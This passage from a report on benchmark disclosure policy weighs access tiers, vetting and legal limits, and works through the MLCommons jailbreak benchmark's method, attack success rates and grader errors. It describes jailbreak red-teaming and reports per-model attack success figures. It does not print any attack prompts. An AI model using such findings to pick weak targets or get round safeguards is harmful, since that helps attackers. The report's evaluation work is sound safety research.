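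The procedure has a more serious gap for harmful-content benchmarks. The committee meets only when researchers want to withhold something, so a team that wants to publish a full set of weapons questions with answers needs no approval. Navaie designed the procedure to stop researchers from using safety as an excuse for secrecy, and it does that fairly well. A benchmark owner who also worries about releasing too much would have to send proposals to publish to the same committee.

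The code is also largely untested. Navaie's audit of eight alignment papers found that raters could apply the code's scoring rubric fairly consistently (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this doesn't show whether a committee would make good decisions on dangerous material. Navaie has some evidence that outside checks are rare. In a pilot with ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim, although only one person coded the papers and the 95% confidence interval for the share that cite such a check runs up to 27.8%.

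### What four projects release now

Current projects mix these controls in different ways. The most recent of the four in the table comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its *Toward a safer future*, published on December 1, 2026, introduces a safety index that combines four public tests with one of the company's own.

| Project | Open to anyone | Open with conditions | Withheld or unclear |
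|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, Frontier Hazard Tracker | Scores, charts and their data, reports on 78 models | None listed | Benchmark items withheld |
| Artificial Analysis, Safety Index | Scores and a description of the method; the four outside tests are at least partly public | None listed | Unclear for the prompts of its own test |
| Xie and colleagues, SORRY-Bench | Description, categories and testing code | All requests, after accepting a licence | None listed |
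| Timm and colleagues, AI Security Leaderboard | Rankings, estimated costs, redacted report | Unredacted report, for approved applicants | Some attacks held back |

All four publish their scores, so anyone can compare the models, but they differ in how thoroughly an outsider can check those scores. A researcher who accepts the SORRY-Bench licence can rerun the whole test, while a reader of Gray Swan's tracker can recalculate a chart but can't inspect any of the benchmark items.

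A benchmark described as public may also be only partly released. One of the four outside tests in the Artificial Analysis index is based on FORTRESS, a set of more than 1,010 adversarial prompts on national security and public safety. Scale AI, which made FORTRESS, released only 500 of them publicly. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, so those developers receive the prompts whether or not the public does.

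Gray Swan also can't fully control who knows the attacks in its tests, because it gets them from public competitions. In one that ran in November 2026, 4,508 people took part and 1,179 of them broke at least one model's safeguards. Each of those 1,179 people knows an attack that worked, even if nobody outside Gray Swan knows which attacks it uses in its benchmarks.

Xie and colleagues wrote most of SORRY-Bench's basic requests themselves, but adapted a small portion from ten earlier datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, which are both public. SORRY-Bench's licence can't keep anyone from the originals. The licence is a reasonable safeguard for a set of requests without answers, but it would be far too weak for expert answers about weapons.

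### Who vetting shuts out

Vetting usually relies on an employer or a reputation as a sign of trustworthiness. Zhu and colleagues ask applicants for their relevant institutional affiliation, and Timm and colleagues offer their full report to "established" security researchers. The Forum's middle tier refers to "trusted members of the research community". A student, a freelance security tester or a retired virologist may struggle to meet these conditions, even with a good reason to look at the data and a safe place to keep it.

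Researchers in poorer countries face extra obstacles to getting access. Owners may not recognise their universities, and they are less likely to know someone in the network who can vouch for them. Giving access through government AI safety institutes wouldn't solve this, because most countries don't have one. Of the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Kenya is the only one in Africa, and none is in Latin America or South Asia.

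Excluding people outside well-known institutions can make a benchmark worse. SORRY-Bench includes its requests translated into Tamil, Malayalam and Marathi. If a translation made a harmful request harmless, the benchmark would wrongly penalise a model for answering it. Speakers of those languages are the most likely to notice such an error, and many of them work in India. SORRY-Bench's click-through licence lets them check the translations, but a rule that favoured well-known institutions might not.

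An affiliation is also weak evidence that an applicant will keep a file safe. Staff at a large laboratory can be careless, while a person working alone can use an encrypted computer with no internet connection. An owner could instead judge applicants mainly on their plan for handling the data, and accept a reference from a researcher who already has access. For answers about weapons, where one leak could be very harmful, the owner would still want to confirm each applicant's identity, which would exclude some people.

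Owners could let those people work on the benchmark without receiving the file. A researcher in Nairobi could send in a program that looks for mistranslated or duplicate requests, and the owner could run it and return the codes of the items it flagged. The owner would need to read the program first, because a hostile one could print the items. Owners could also publish how many applications they received and rejected, by country and type of applicant, so that others could see whom the vetting excludes. Navaie's appeals process would not help a rejected applicant much, because it covers challenges to a restriction and to the committee behind it, but not a refusal to give an individual access.

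## A worked case: the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark of October 2026

In October 2026, MLCommons released version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark under a mixture of these controls. It published some results, gave only approved reviewers access to the attacks, and held back other results until it could measure them more precisely. Maple and colleagues give reasons for most of these choices, so readers can judge whether the reasons are sound.

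### How the test works

The benchmark starts with 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazard categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy. Each model gets every seed both as a plain request and in a disguised form. The seeds come from AILuminate's public practice prompts, which were shortlisted after a trial run on 12 models. A prompt had to draw an unsafe answer from at least two of those models, and the shortlist favoured prompts that most of the models handled safely. Two reviewers then picked the seeds from the shortlist. The seeds are therefore not a random sample of what people might ask about each hazard.

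MLCommons took all twelve attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and sorted them with a public classification that it released in February (MLCommons, 2026). The results cover only eleven attacks because a limitation of the automatic grader affected the other one.

All eight models have downloadable weights. MLCommons chose them by download count on Hugging Face, allowing each company at most one small model (up to 31 billion parameters) and one large one. It selected ten but lost two when the company hosting the models changed its offerings, leaving three small models and five large ones. Excluding models that run only on their developers' servers helped MLCommons keep its prompts private, but it also means the results don't cover any of the leading proprietary models.

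The grader is a group of AI models that scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales. One measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the other whether it gives practical help. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. A chatbot that answered the cinema question with "Go ahead, everyone does it" would therefore fail, even though it revealed nothing about the doors.

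The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

RG = (share of safe answers to plain requests) − (share of safe answers under attack)

The gap equals the rise in the unsafe rate, since every answer counts as either safe or unsafe. Across all models and hazards, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. A negative gap means a model gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

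| Hazard | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

Failure rates vary much less between hazards under attack than they do with plain requests. Violent crime has the largest gap between its plain and attacked failure rates, mainly because the models almost never failed on the plain requests.

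The average gap of 7.57 points describes few of the models well. The three small models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five large ones averaged roughly zero. Three of the large models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps. They may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the grader may have scored their answers wrongly. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which.

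They also warn against reading the result as progress since version 0.5, which found a gap of 19.8 points in 2025. The models, seeds, attacks and grader have all changed since then.

### How reliable the numbers are

The plain-request results are based on few unsafe answers. Each hazard has 192 answers to plain requests, from eight models given the same 24 seeds, so the 1.56% rate for violent crime represents three unsafe answers. A different choice of 24 seeds could have given a noticeably different rate.

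The test may have been unfair to Qwen 2.5 7B. MLCommons meant to exclude any model it had used to build the attacks, but found after running the benchmark that it had used Qwen to help generate one of them. Testers had also used Qwen to choose the attacks' settings. Qwen's gap may therefore be too large, though Maple and colleagues calculate that removing the affected attack wouldn't change its grade.

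The grader is a bigger problem. Maple and colleagues compared it with human judgements of 859 answers. It passed 16.4% of the answers that people considered unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those they considered safe. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower in the main test, because a rate of 37.9% would have led it to flag at least 37.9% of all answers, and it flagged 18.65%. The published results don't include the false-alarm rate for the main test.

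This matters because answers to disguised requests are harder to grade. Suppose that 8% of the answers were truly unsafe both with and without attacks, and that the grader missed 16.4% of those in both conditions. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the safe answers to plain requests and 13% of the safe answers under attack, it would report unsafe rates of about 11% and 19%, and the whole gap would be grader error. That is an extreme case, and a much larger shift in false alarms would be needed to explain the 21-point gap among the small models. But the published data don't rule out this explanation for the overall result.

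The human labels also have limits. Nine people independently judged the first 40 answers and agreed well on which were unsafe (0.88 on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect), but a single reviewer labelled the rest. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise. They have more confidence in the models' grades, which compare each model with a reference model, because errors that affect every model equally partly cancel out. They acknowledge that some errors may affect certain models more than others.

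### What MLCommons published and withheld

| Part | Public | For approved reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Overall grade and Resilience Gap for each named model; results by hazard and by attack category, averaged over the models | Evidence behind each model's results on each hazard and attack category |
| Attacks | The classification | The attacks used, the disguised prompts, the code, and which attack went with which seed |
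| Grader | Its stages, rubric, rules for an unsafe answer and measured error rates | The AI models in it, their instructions and its thresholds |
| Records | None | Prompts, answers, human labels and scores |

MLCommons now names the models it tested in version 1.0 of the benchmark, whereas it removed their names from the results page for the *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. It gave developers 14 days' notice, and they could refuse publication only if a model's licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. A developer therefore couldn't block publication of an embarrassing score, which removes one cause of the one-sided public record described in the last section.

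Keeping the grader's components secret makes the test harder to game, but unlike keeping the attacks secret, it also prevents outsiders from running the grader on new answers to find its errors. This matters because the grader is the weakest part of the benchmark.

### Judging a release by its worst outcome

MLCommons treated every disclosure decision as irreversible and judged each one by the worst harm that could realistically follow, not the typical harm. For each hazard, it considered how severe the harm would be, how many people it could affect and whether anyone could undo it. It then asked whether the content has a lawful use, whether attackers lack information or lack materials, and how sophisticated the likely attackers are.

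Most of these questions fit the earlier formula for expected added harm, N × Δp × H. Severity and scale determine H. If attackers already have the information and lack only the materials, publishing an answer adds little to Δp. The worst-case rule replaces the average H with the largest realistic H, which matters most when misuse is usually minor but occasionally disastrous.

The rule sets no minimum probability beyond the word "realistic", so an owner who wants to withhold something can usually imagine a bad enough outcome. The list of questions also omits the possible benefits of publication, apart from asking about lawful uses. In practice, MLCommons did consider these benefits, and treated its two most sensitive hazards differently because of them.

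For indiscriminate weapons, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average over all the models. The worst outcomes would be catastrophic and hard to contain, and a lack of specialised knowledge holds attackers back. An attacker could use a table of each model's results to find a model that provides that knowledge, and developers can't repair models that have already been downloaded.

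Child sexual exploitation received equally close scrutiny because such content has no lawful purpose. But child-safety experts told MLCommons that results for each model would help organisations that respond to this abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish them in a later version. Maple and colleagues mention no similar advice from people who work to prevent weapons attacks.

Such people might have asked for more detail. The 17.85% rate for weapons is an average, so it could mean that all eight models failed at about that rate, or that three failed 45% of the time and the other five less than 2%. A company choosing one of these models to run on its own systems would want to know which. It could guess from each model's overall gap, but an attacker could make the same guess and start with the model that has the largest gap.

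Other evaluators have decided differently. Gray Swan publishes results on chemical and biological misuse for each named model. For example, it reports that single jailbreak attempts seeking help with biological weapons succeeded 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also names the models it ranks. If attackers can already compare many models from these results, withholding the weapons results for eight more protects less than it seems to. It could still matter for a model that no other evaluator has covered.

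### Waiting for margins of error

Version 1.0 doesn't give each model's results for any of the eleven hazard categories, including the mild ones. MLCommons left them out for the sake of accuracy, after one of its member organisations suggested publishing results this sensitive only with margins of error and MLCommons adopted that condition.

The benchmark couldn't meet this requirement because each model answered only 24 plain requests per hazard. If one of the 24 answers was unsafe, the observed rate would be 4.2%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 21%, even if the requests were a random sample. A second unsafe answer would double the rate. A table of these rates could wrongly rank one model as worse than another at refusing requests for child abuse material, which would be unfair to its developer and might mislead people trying to protect children.

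The attacks produce more answers per hazard, but all of them are variations on the same 24 requests. More seeds would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct the grader's errors, and the grader returns only "safe" or "unsafe" with no measure of its confidence. If it raised too many false alarms, the estimate would still be wrong with 10,000 seeds.

The condition is good, but MLCommons applies it unevenly. It published an overall Resilience Gap for each named model, and those numbers depend on the same grader. Pooling the hazards reduces the sampling problem, since each model answered 264 plain requests in total, but it doesn't reduce grader error. MLCommons plans a better grader and a larger set of human labels for version 1.1. It hasn't committed to a date for releasing the withheld results, so it could also use the condition to justify withholding them indefinitely.

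### What an outsider can check

Anyone can check that the rates for the eleven hazards average to the two headline figures, as they should when each hazard has the same number of seeds. An outsider can also roughly test the plain-request results by downloading the models, sending them some of the public practice prompts and marking the answers with the public rubric.

Nobody can repeat the attacked half of the test without approval. An outsider could assemble a different set of attacks from the public classification and see whether small models again did worse than large ones. If the results differed, the outsider couldn't tell whether the difference came from the attacks, the grader or a mistake by MLCommons.

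Even checking the plain-request results could break MLCommons' rules. Under its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, as they stood in November 2025, publishing unofficial results from any part of the AILuminate suite is "strictly prohibited". This stops a company from advertising a practice score as official, but as written it also covers a researcher who reruns the practice prompts and finds an error. It's unclear whether MLCommons could enforce the rule against someone who never agreed to it, but the threat alone might discourage a university group. An exception for replications clearly labelled as unofficial would solve the problem.

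### How independent the review is

The remaining checks depend on who gets access to the full records. MLCommons keeps these records for "authorized auditors and researchers" and decides whom to authorise. Maple and colleagues don't explain how to apply, what would disqualify an applicant or whether a reviewer may publish criticism without permission. The only review they report so far is of the attack code, by a member organisation they don't name.

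MLCommons tells developers that its jailbreak benchmark lets them demonstrate reliability under "rigorous, independent evaluation". The benchmark is independent in that no developer marks its own model, but it is less independent of the industry as a whole. MLCommons' *Our Members* page describes the consortium as "community-funded", with more than 125 members. Its *Join Our Community* page says representatives of voting members can chair working groups and elect the board. In December 2025, its *Leadership* page listed board members from Google, Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm and Meta.

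Two of the eight models in version 1.0 are Google's, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, is among the three with negative gaps. Nothing suggests favouritism, and the download rule left MLCommons little freedom over which models to test. It had far more freedom over the attacks, their settings and the grader, which outsiders can't see. A review by a member can catch honest mistakes in the code, but it does little to reassure someone who suspects the members of going easy on themselves, especially when readers don't know whether the reviewer makes one of the models.

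Membership is fairly open, since academics, individuals and small startups can join for free. But affiliates, who have a looser status described on MLCommons' *Get Involved* page, are "silent participants" with no access to closed activities. A critic who wants to see the evidence may therefore have to join MLCommons or persuade it to grant access.

Maple and colleagues themselves want verification to rest on retained evidence and independent review, and suggest third-party checks and secure stores of evidence. MLCommons could meet that standard by letting a body outside its membership choose the reviewers and guarantee their right to publish conclusions, with only attack details removed. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, offers a partial model in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of serious flaws where this is likely to reduce harm, but keeps its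 freedom to publish.

The grader flagged only 234 of the 2,112 answers to plain requests, so such a reviewer could start by reading all 234, along with random samples of the answers flagged under attack and of those the grader passed. The reviewer could then estimate the true unsafe rate with and without attacks, and so how much of the 7.57-point gap is real. MLCommons could publish those estimates without revealing any of the attacks.

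## Laws and review procedures that already limit publication

MLCommons made its own rules for releasing the jailbreak benchmark, as most benchmark owners do. Conferences, hosting sites, funders and the criminal law also impose some rules on benchmark owners. Most of these outside rules mainly serve other purposes, such as protecting research participants or stopping weapons exports, so they only partly cover test data.

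### The conference checklist

Authors who submit a paper to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, must fill in a checklist that includes the question mentioned earlier about safeguards for releasing high-risk data or models. They answer yes, no or "NA" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. The checklist doesn't define "high risk", so authors decide for themselves whether the question applies.

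Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) provide an example of how researchers answer the checklist in *AutoRed*, which presents a method for generating prompts that draw harmful answers from models. The team used the method to build test sets of 820 and 6,342 prompts, and the smaller set worked on GPT-4o 82% of the time. They answered yes to the safeguards question because users must accept a responsible-use policy and because they had filtered out "unsafe, highly sensitive, or illegal content". The use policy is a safeguard, though a weak one. The filter is puzzling because the team chose these prompts for their success in getting unsafe answers, and in its justification the team doesn't say what the filter removed.

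Another answer gives a reviewer even less to check. Authors have to state whether they credited the datasets they used and mentioned the licences. Diao and colleagues answered yes and wrote that all the datasets were public and properly cited, but didn't mention the licences. This one example shows how little detail the form requires, though not how carefully most authors answer.

The checklist's instructions say that answering "no" or "NA" is generally not grounds for rejection. Under the main handbook from NeurIPS (2026), a reviewer with ethical concerns can refer a paper to an ethics committee. The committee comments on the paper and the authors can reply, but only the programme chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases. If a paper violates the conference's code of ethics, the organisers can also revoke its publication and inform the authors' institutions and other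 conferences.

Rejecting a paper doesn't remove it or its dataset from the web if they are already posted. NeurIPS lets authors post their papers online before review, and many datasets go up at the same time. Authors can also submit a rejected paper elsewhere, though they may face similar checklist questions. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, for papers on language processing, is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist.

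### Conference rules that favour publication

The hosting guidelines for NeurIPS's evaluations and datasets track require authors to make an accepted dataset public by the deadline for the final paper (NeurIPS, 2026). If authors don't, the organisers may remove the paper from the conference.

NeurIPS (2026) lets authors gate access to a dataset only as an exception. The gate must be necessary for the public good, and a large section of the public must be able to pass it. Applicants must get a quick response, and someone must guarantee to maintain the system for many years. Its example of a good reason is sensitive medical data. A set of weapons questions might qualify too, but a vetted network that favours established institutions would probably be too exclusive. An author who gates a dataset without a good reason risks rejection before review.

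The track allows a private held-out set, but the public items must be the paper's main contribution. A researcher with 50 public questions and 950 private ones might therefore struggle to get the benchmark accepted, even if keeping those 950 private made its scores trustworthy.

As of this year, authors must also supply a machine-readable description of a dataset's limits and social impact, including the risks of misuse and any measures against them. NeurIPS (2026) says the change is partly meant to reduce misuse. Omitting the description can lead to rejection. But an author can meet the requirement by disclosing a serious danger and still publish the dataset. The rule also applies only to new datasets, so a team that submits just an executable test environment, as some makers of cyber tests do, doesn't need a description.

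Authors who use Hugging Face normally have to make the dataset public when they submit the paper, so anyone can download a dangerous answer key before an ethics reviewer finds it. Kaggle and Harvard Dataverse offer private preview links, which would let reviewers examine the data before the public can. NeurIPS could require such links for any dataset whose authors report a high risk of misuse.

### Ethics boards and hosting sites

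A university's ethics board protects the people who take part in research, but a benchmark made of written questions may have no participants except the annotators. Diao and colleagues paid people to label some of their data, but answered "NA" to the question about board approval because the work "posed no risk to participants". A board reviewing such a project would consider the effect on the annotators, not what a stranger could do with the prompts. Under US federal rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces.

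Hosting sites' terms of service apply to more benchmark authors than conference rules do, because almost everyone who publishes a dataset uses a hosting site. NeurIPS leaves it to authors to read and follow the site's terms. A site can enforce its terms by removing a file or closing an account, without going to court.

These rules have to allow for material that both attackers and defenders use. GitHub, for example, has explicitly permitted dual-use security research since 2021 but forbids using the site to support ongoing attacks. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) gives a public GitHub page for a benchmark that pairs 8,504 requests with working commands for security tools, some of which break into systems or crack passwords. The commands follow public manuals, so the benchmark probably adds little to what an attacker could already find. A ban on all such material would also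 hurt people who defend networks.

Hosting sites can more easily remove clearly illegal files than judge whether an answer key contains a step that a skilled attacker is missing. They also tend to act only after someone complains, when others may already have copies.

### US policy on dangerous biology

Biology has some of the most detailed rules on dangerous research. In July 2026, the US replaced its main policy with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which restricts certain research abroad and "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes that make gain-of-function research dangerous, including making an agent spread more easily, undermining vaccines and recreating an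 extinct agent.

The ban on gain-of-function research doesn't seem to cover a benchmark, even one with expert answers about weapons, because writing a test question doesn't change any organism. If a federally funded team made a virus more transmissible to check its answer key, the ban would cover that experiment, but it wouldn't stop the team from publishing a key written from memory.

The policy's wider duties come closer to covering test data. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the policy adds review and reporting requirements for all life sciences research. A federally funded virology laboratory that wrote a benchmark might have to report it, but only if its funder counted question-writing as life sciences research, which is unclear. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*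 (2026) reports that the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects. Monitoring how biologists use AI is also different from reviewing the tests that AI researchers publish.

The policy places obligations on researchers and institutions that receive federal money for life sciences, according to Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, a law firm's summary. Under the executive order behind the policy, agencies can revoke a violator's grants and refuse new ones for up to five years. An AI company that pays for its own benchmark has no such grant to lose. Many of the people who write tests of AI models' weapons knowledge work for companies or nonprofits, so a rule tied to life sciences grants would miss many of them even if it explicitly covered test data.

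US policy in this area has also changed quickly. Institutions had prepared for a 2024 policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Butler Snow notes that the new policy relies less on lists and more on a general assessment of risk. Officials could probably extend a risk-based policy to cover test data more easily than they could a list of pathogens, but the gain-of-function ban still applies only when someone enhances a biological agent.

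### Export controls on technical information

US export law covers technical information as well as goods, which is why outside lawyers reviewed the questions in WMDP. A request without an answer rarely contains information the law covers, but an expert answer might, for instance if it explained how to run controlled production equipment. Emailing that answer to a colleague abroad, or showing it to a foreign citizen in the United States, can count as an export and require a licence.

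The main civilian export rules, the Export Administration Regulations, generally don't apply to information that is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. They can therefore put more obstacles in the way of a safer benchmark release than a riskier one. An author who posts a technical answer key openly may fall outside the rules, while an author who sends it to three vetted virologists abroad, on condition that they don't share it, may need a licence.

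The separate arms regulations are stricter about publication. They cover military technical data, and the State Department's position is that people need its approval before publishing such data. Most refusal tests contain no such data, but the answer key to a weapons test might. Wilful violations of either set of rules can lead to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Anyone who writes a weapons test therefore has good reason to consult a lawyer, although the lawyer's approval would only mean that the release was legal.

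### Child abuse images and the UK testing scheme

Child sexual abuse material is different because possession alone is a crime in the UK and many other countries, so a researcher can break the law by running a test without publishing anything. The test produces no illegal images if the image model refuses every request, but the researcher can't know in advance that it will. The UK government acknowledged in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that criminal liability was stopping developers from carrying out safety tests.

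Parliament changed the law in two ways in 2026. One was to create a new offence in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April and takes effect in stages, according to Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences*. Under the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a "thing" for creating child abuse images, or for facilitating their creation, can go to prison for up to five years. This offence was not yet in force in August 2026.

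The UK government's factsheet on the law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that the offence targets offenders who tune AI models to produce abuse images, and won't criminalise AI developers. But the wording is broad enough to worry a benchmark author, because a "thing" includes information in electronic form. A prosecutor could argue that a file of jailbreaks, written to get abuse images out of an ordinary image model, is information made to facilitate their creation. It is a defence that the purpose was to prevent or investigate crime, but the author would have to prove it.

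In the UK, it is an offence to possess an item, including text, that contains advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. A tester who checks whether a chatbot refuses to give such advice, and saves the reply, could therefore have an illegal file if the model complies.

The other change, a "technology testing defence", is meant to solve this problem for approved testers. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) sets out how it would work. Ministers draft regulations that create the defence, and Parliament has to approve the draft. The Secretary of State can then authorise particular people or organisations to test whether a technology can produce illegal material, without a parliamentary vote on each authorisation. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees to recover their costs, and suspend or withdraw permission. The regulations may also make it a crime to break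 the conditions, punishable by a fine at most.

The original version of the Crime and Policing Bill covered only investigations of child abuse image-generators. The responsible Home Office minister told the opposition in a letter, *Crime and Policing Bill*, that the government was widening the plan to include extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025). The defence applies only to listed offences, although ministers can amend the list by further regulations. The Act doesn't protect anyone who runs a test until the regulations and authorisations are in place.

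Under this scheme, an authorised tester could report that a model failed 3% of requests, but the images behind that number would remain illegal for everyone else to possess. Outsiders would have to trust the tester or persuade the government to authorise a second one. The government's examples of suitable testers are AI developers and child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation. If most authorised testers were developers, companies would largely be checking their own models. University researchers might find the fees and conditions too burdensome, depending on how ministers set them.

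### Terrorism, privacy and copyright

Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 also makes it a crime for people to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist unless they have a reasonable excuse, which can include academic research. A researcher who wrote the answer key to a weapons benchmark could probably rely on that excuse, but someone who downloaded the key out of curiosity might not be able to. Open publication could therefore put readers at legal risk as well as help attackers.

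Privacy and copyright law can apply to any item that contains personal details or copyrighted text, even if the item is harmless. NeurIPS asks authors to include as little personal information as possible, get consent or explain why they couldn't, and respect the licences of the data they use. Authors can often comply without weakening the test by inventing the people in their items or, as HarmBench does, releasing only hashes of copyrighted text.

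### Legal risk for people who test in good faith

A company's terms of service can also restrict researchers who want to run a harmful-content benchmark on its commercial model. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven leading developers' policies. None of the developers fully protected outside researchers who tested its models. The terms for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini didn't let researchers jailbreak the models, even to assess threats to US national security. Researchers who did so risked losing their accounts or facing legal action.

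The policy brief proposes a "safe harbour", a promise that people who test in good faith won't suffer these consequences. Companies and the US Department of Justice already give some protection of this kind to people who look for flaws in ordinary software. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for the same protection in AI.

A tester's jailbreak looks just like an attacker's, and attackers could claim to be researchers. A company could deal with this by asking testers to register beforehand, or by restoring accounts after a review. Registration would again require deciding who counts as a researcher, and a review might take too long for someone who needs the account to finish a project. Both would still be better than a blanket ban, which deters law-abiding researchers much more than it deters criminals.

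The proposal has made limited progress. AI companies had already pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but Stanford HAI judged more than a year later that they had kept the pledge unevenly. Some companies have since given selected evaluators much deeper access, as Anthropic did with METR and OpenAI with SecureBio. These arrangements help the evaluators a company invites, but not a student who wants to run a public benchmark without asking permission. The UK testing defence is a kind of legal safe harbour, but it covers only authorised testers and a few offences. A company's promise couldn't replace it, because a company can't exempt anyone from criminal law.

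Permission to test a model also doesn't guarantee complete results. When Li, Suryanto and colleagues ran 5,000 KaliBench requests on Claude Opus 5, 1,325 of the answers (26.5%) were blocked or missing, compared with 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude got 59.9% of the answered requests exactly right, or 44.0% of all 5,000 if blocked and missing answers count as failures. A promise not to sue wouldn't have changed this result, because the researchers would have needed Anthropic to relax its filters or run the test for them.

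### Existing instruments compared

The biggest gap concerns dangerous answers published outside these institutions. If a start-up with no federal funding wrote a weapons answer key and posted it on its own website, without submitting it to a conference, none of the research review procedures would require anyone to check it first. Criminal or arms-export law might apply, depending on the country and the file's contents, but the authorities would probably learn of the file only after it was public.

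| Instrument | Whom it binds | Trigger | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist and code of ethics | Authors who submit papers | Submission, or a suspected violation | Reviewers can flag; programme chairs can reject | Rejection, loss of publication, report to the author's institution |
| NeurIPS dataset rules | Authors who submit new datasets | Submission and acceptance | Organisers of the track | Rejection or removal, including for failing to publish the data |
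| University ethics boards | Researchers at the institution | Human participants | The board | Refusal of permission for the study |
| Hosting-site terms | People who upload files | A breach of the terms | The site | Removal of the file or account |
| US high-risk life sciences policy | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Dangerous gain-of-function work and some research abroad; wider reporting duties | Federal funders | Loss of grants, with a bar of up to five years |
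| US export controls | People and organisations that share controlled technical information | Transfer abroad or to a foreign citizen; under the arms rules, also publication | Commerce or State Department; courts in criminal cases | Fines and up to 20 years in prison |
| UK ban on child abuse images | Everyone | Making, possessing or sharing them | Prosecutors and courts | Prison |
| UK image-generator offence (not in force in August 2026) | Everyone | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator | Prosecutors and courts | Up to five years in prison |
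| UK testing defence (requires regulations) | Authorised testers | Testing for listed kinds of illegal material | Secretary of State | Loss of permission, and possibly a fine |
| AI companies' terms of service | Users, including researchers | Forbidden kinds of testing | The company; courts if it sues | Loss of the account or legal action |

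## How regulators use benchmark results in safety rules

Most of the laws in the last section restrict what people can publish or possess. AI safety rules instead use benchmark results to judge whether a developer has tested a model properly and whether the model is safe enough to release. A regulator needs more information than an overall score to judge this, but it can get that information privately.

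### What the EU code requires of a test

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers to things like public health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act doesn't specify which tests to run. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 provides much of the detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign it have to show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list of signatories.

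The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. Signatories can use benchmarks for this, but they must also do open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

The tests must meet three standards. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the conditions of the test. A company can show this by using enough items, running the test several times and keeping the items out of its training data, including by respecting canary strings. External validity means the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

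The code lets companies show that a result is reproducible without publishing the test. Independent researchers can repeat the test, or the company can securely give "adequate amounts" of its data, code and methods to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The second option is similar to the duty to deposit described at the start, but the code doesn't define "adequate", so one company might hand over 1,000 items and another 50. A deposit also shows only that someone could repeat the test. The AI Office, or someone it trusts, still has to repeat it to find out whether the result holds.

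Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they release it. The report must contain all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, how the company scored the evaluations, and how the risks compare with and without safeguards. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. That is more than the single published example that STREAM calls for, but still few. If 5% of a test's items were faulty, a random sample of five would include a faulty item only 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). A sample of a hundred would almost certainly include one, so the AI Office's right to ask for more samples is important.

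The public gets much less, because companies publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. A developer could therefore follow the code without publishing any test items.

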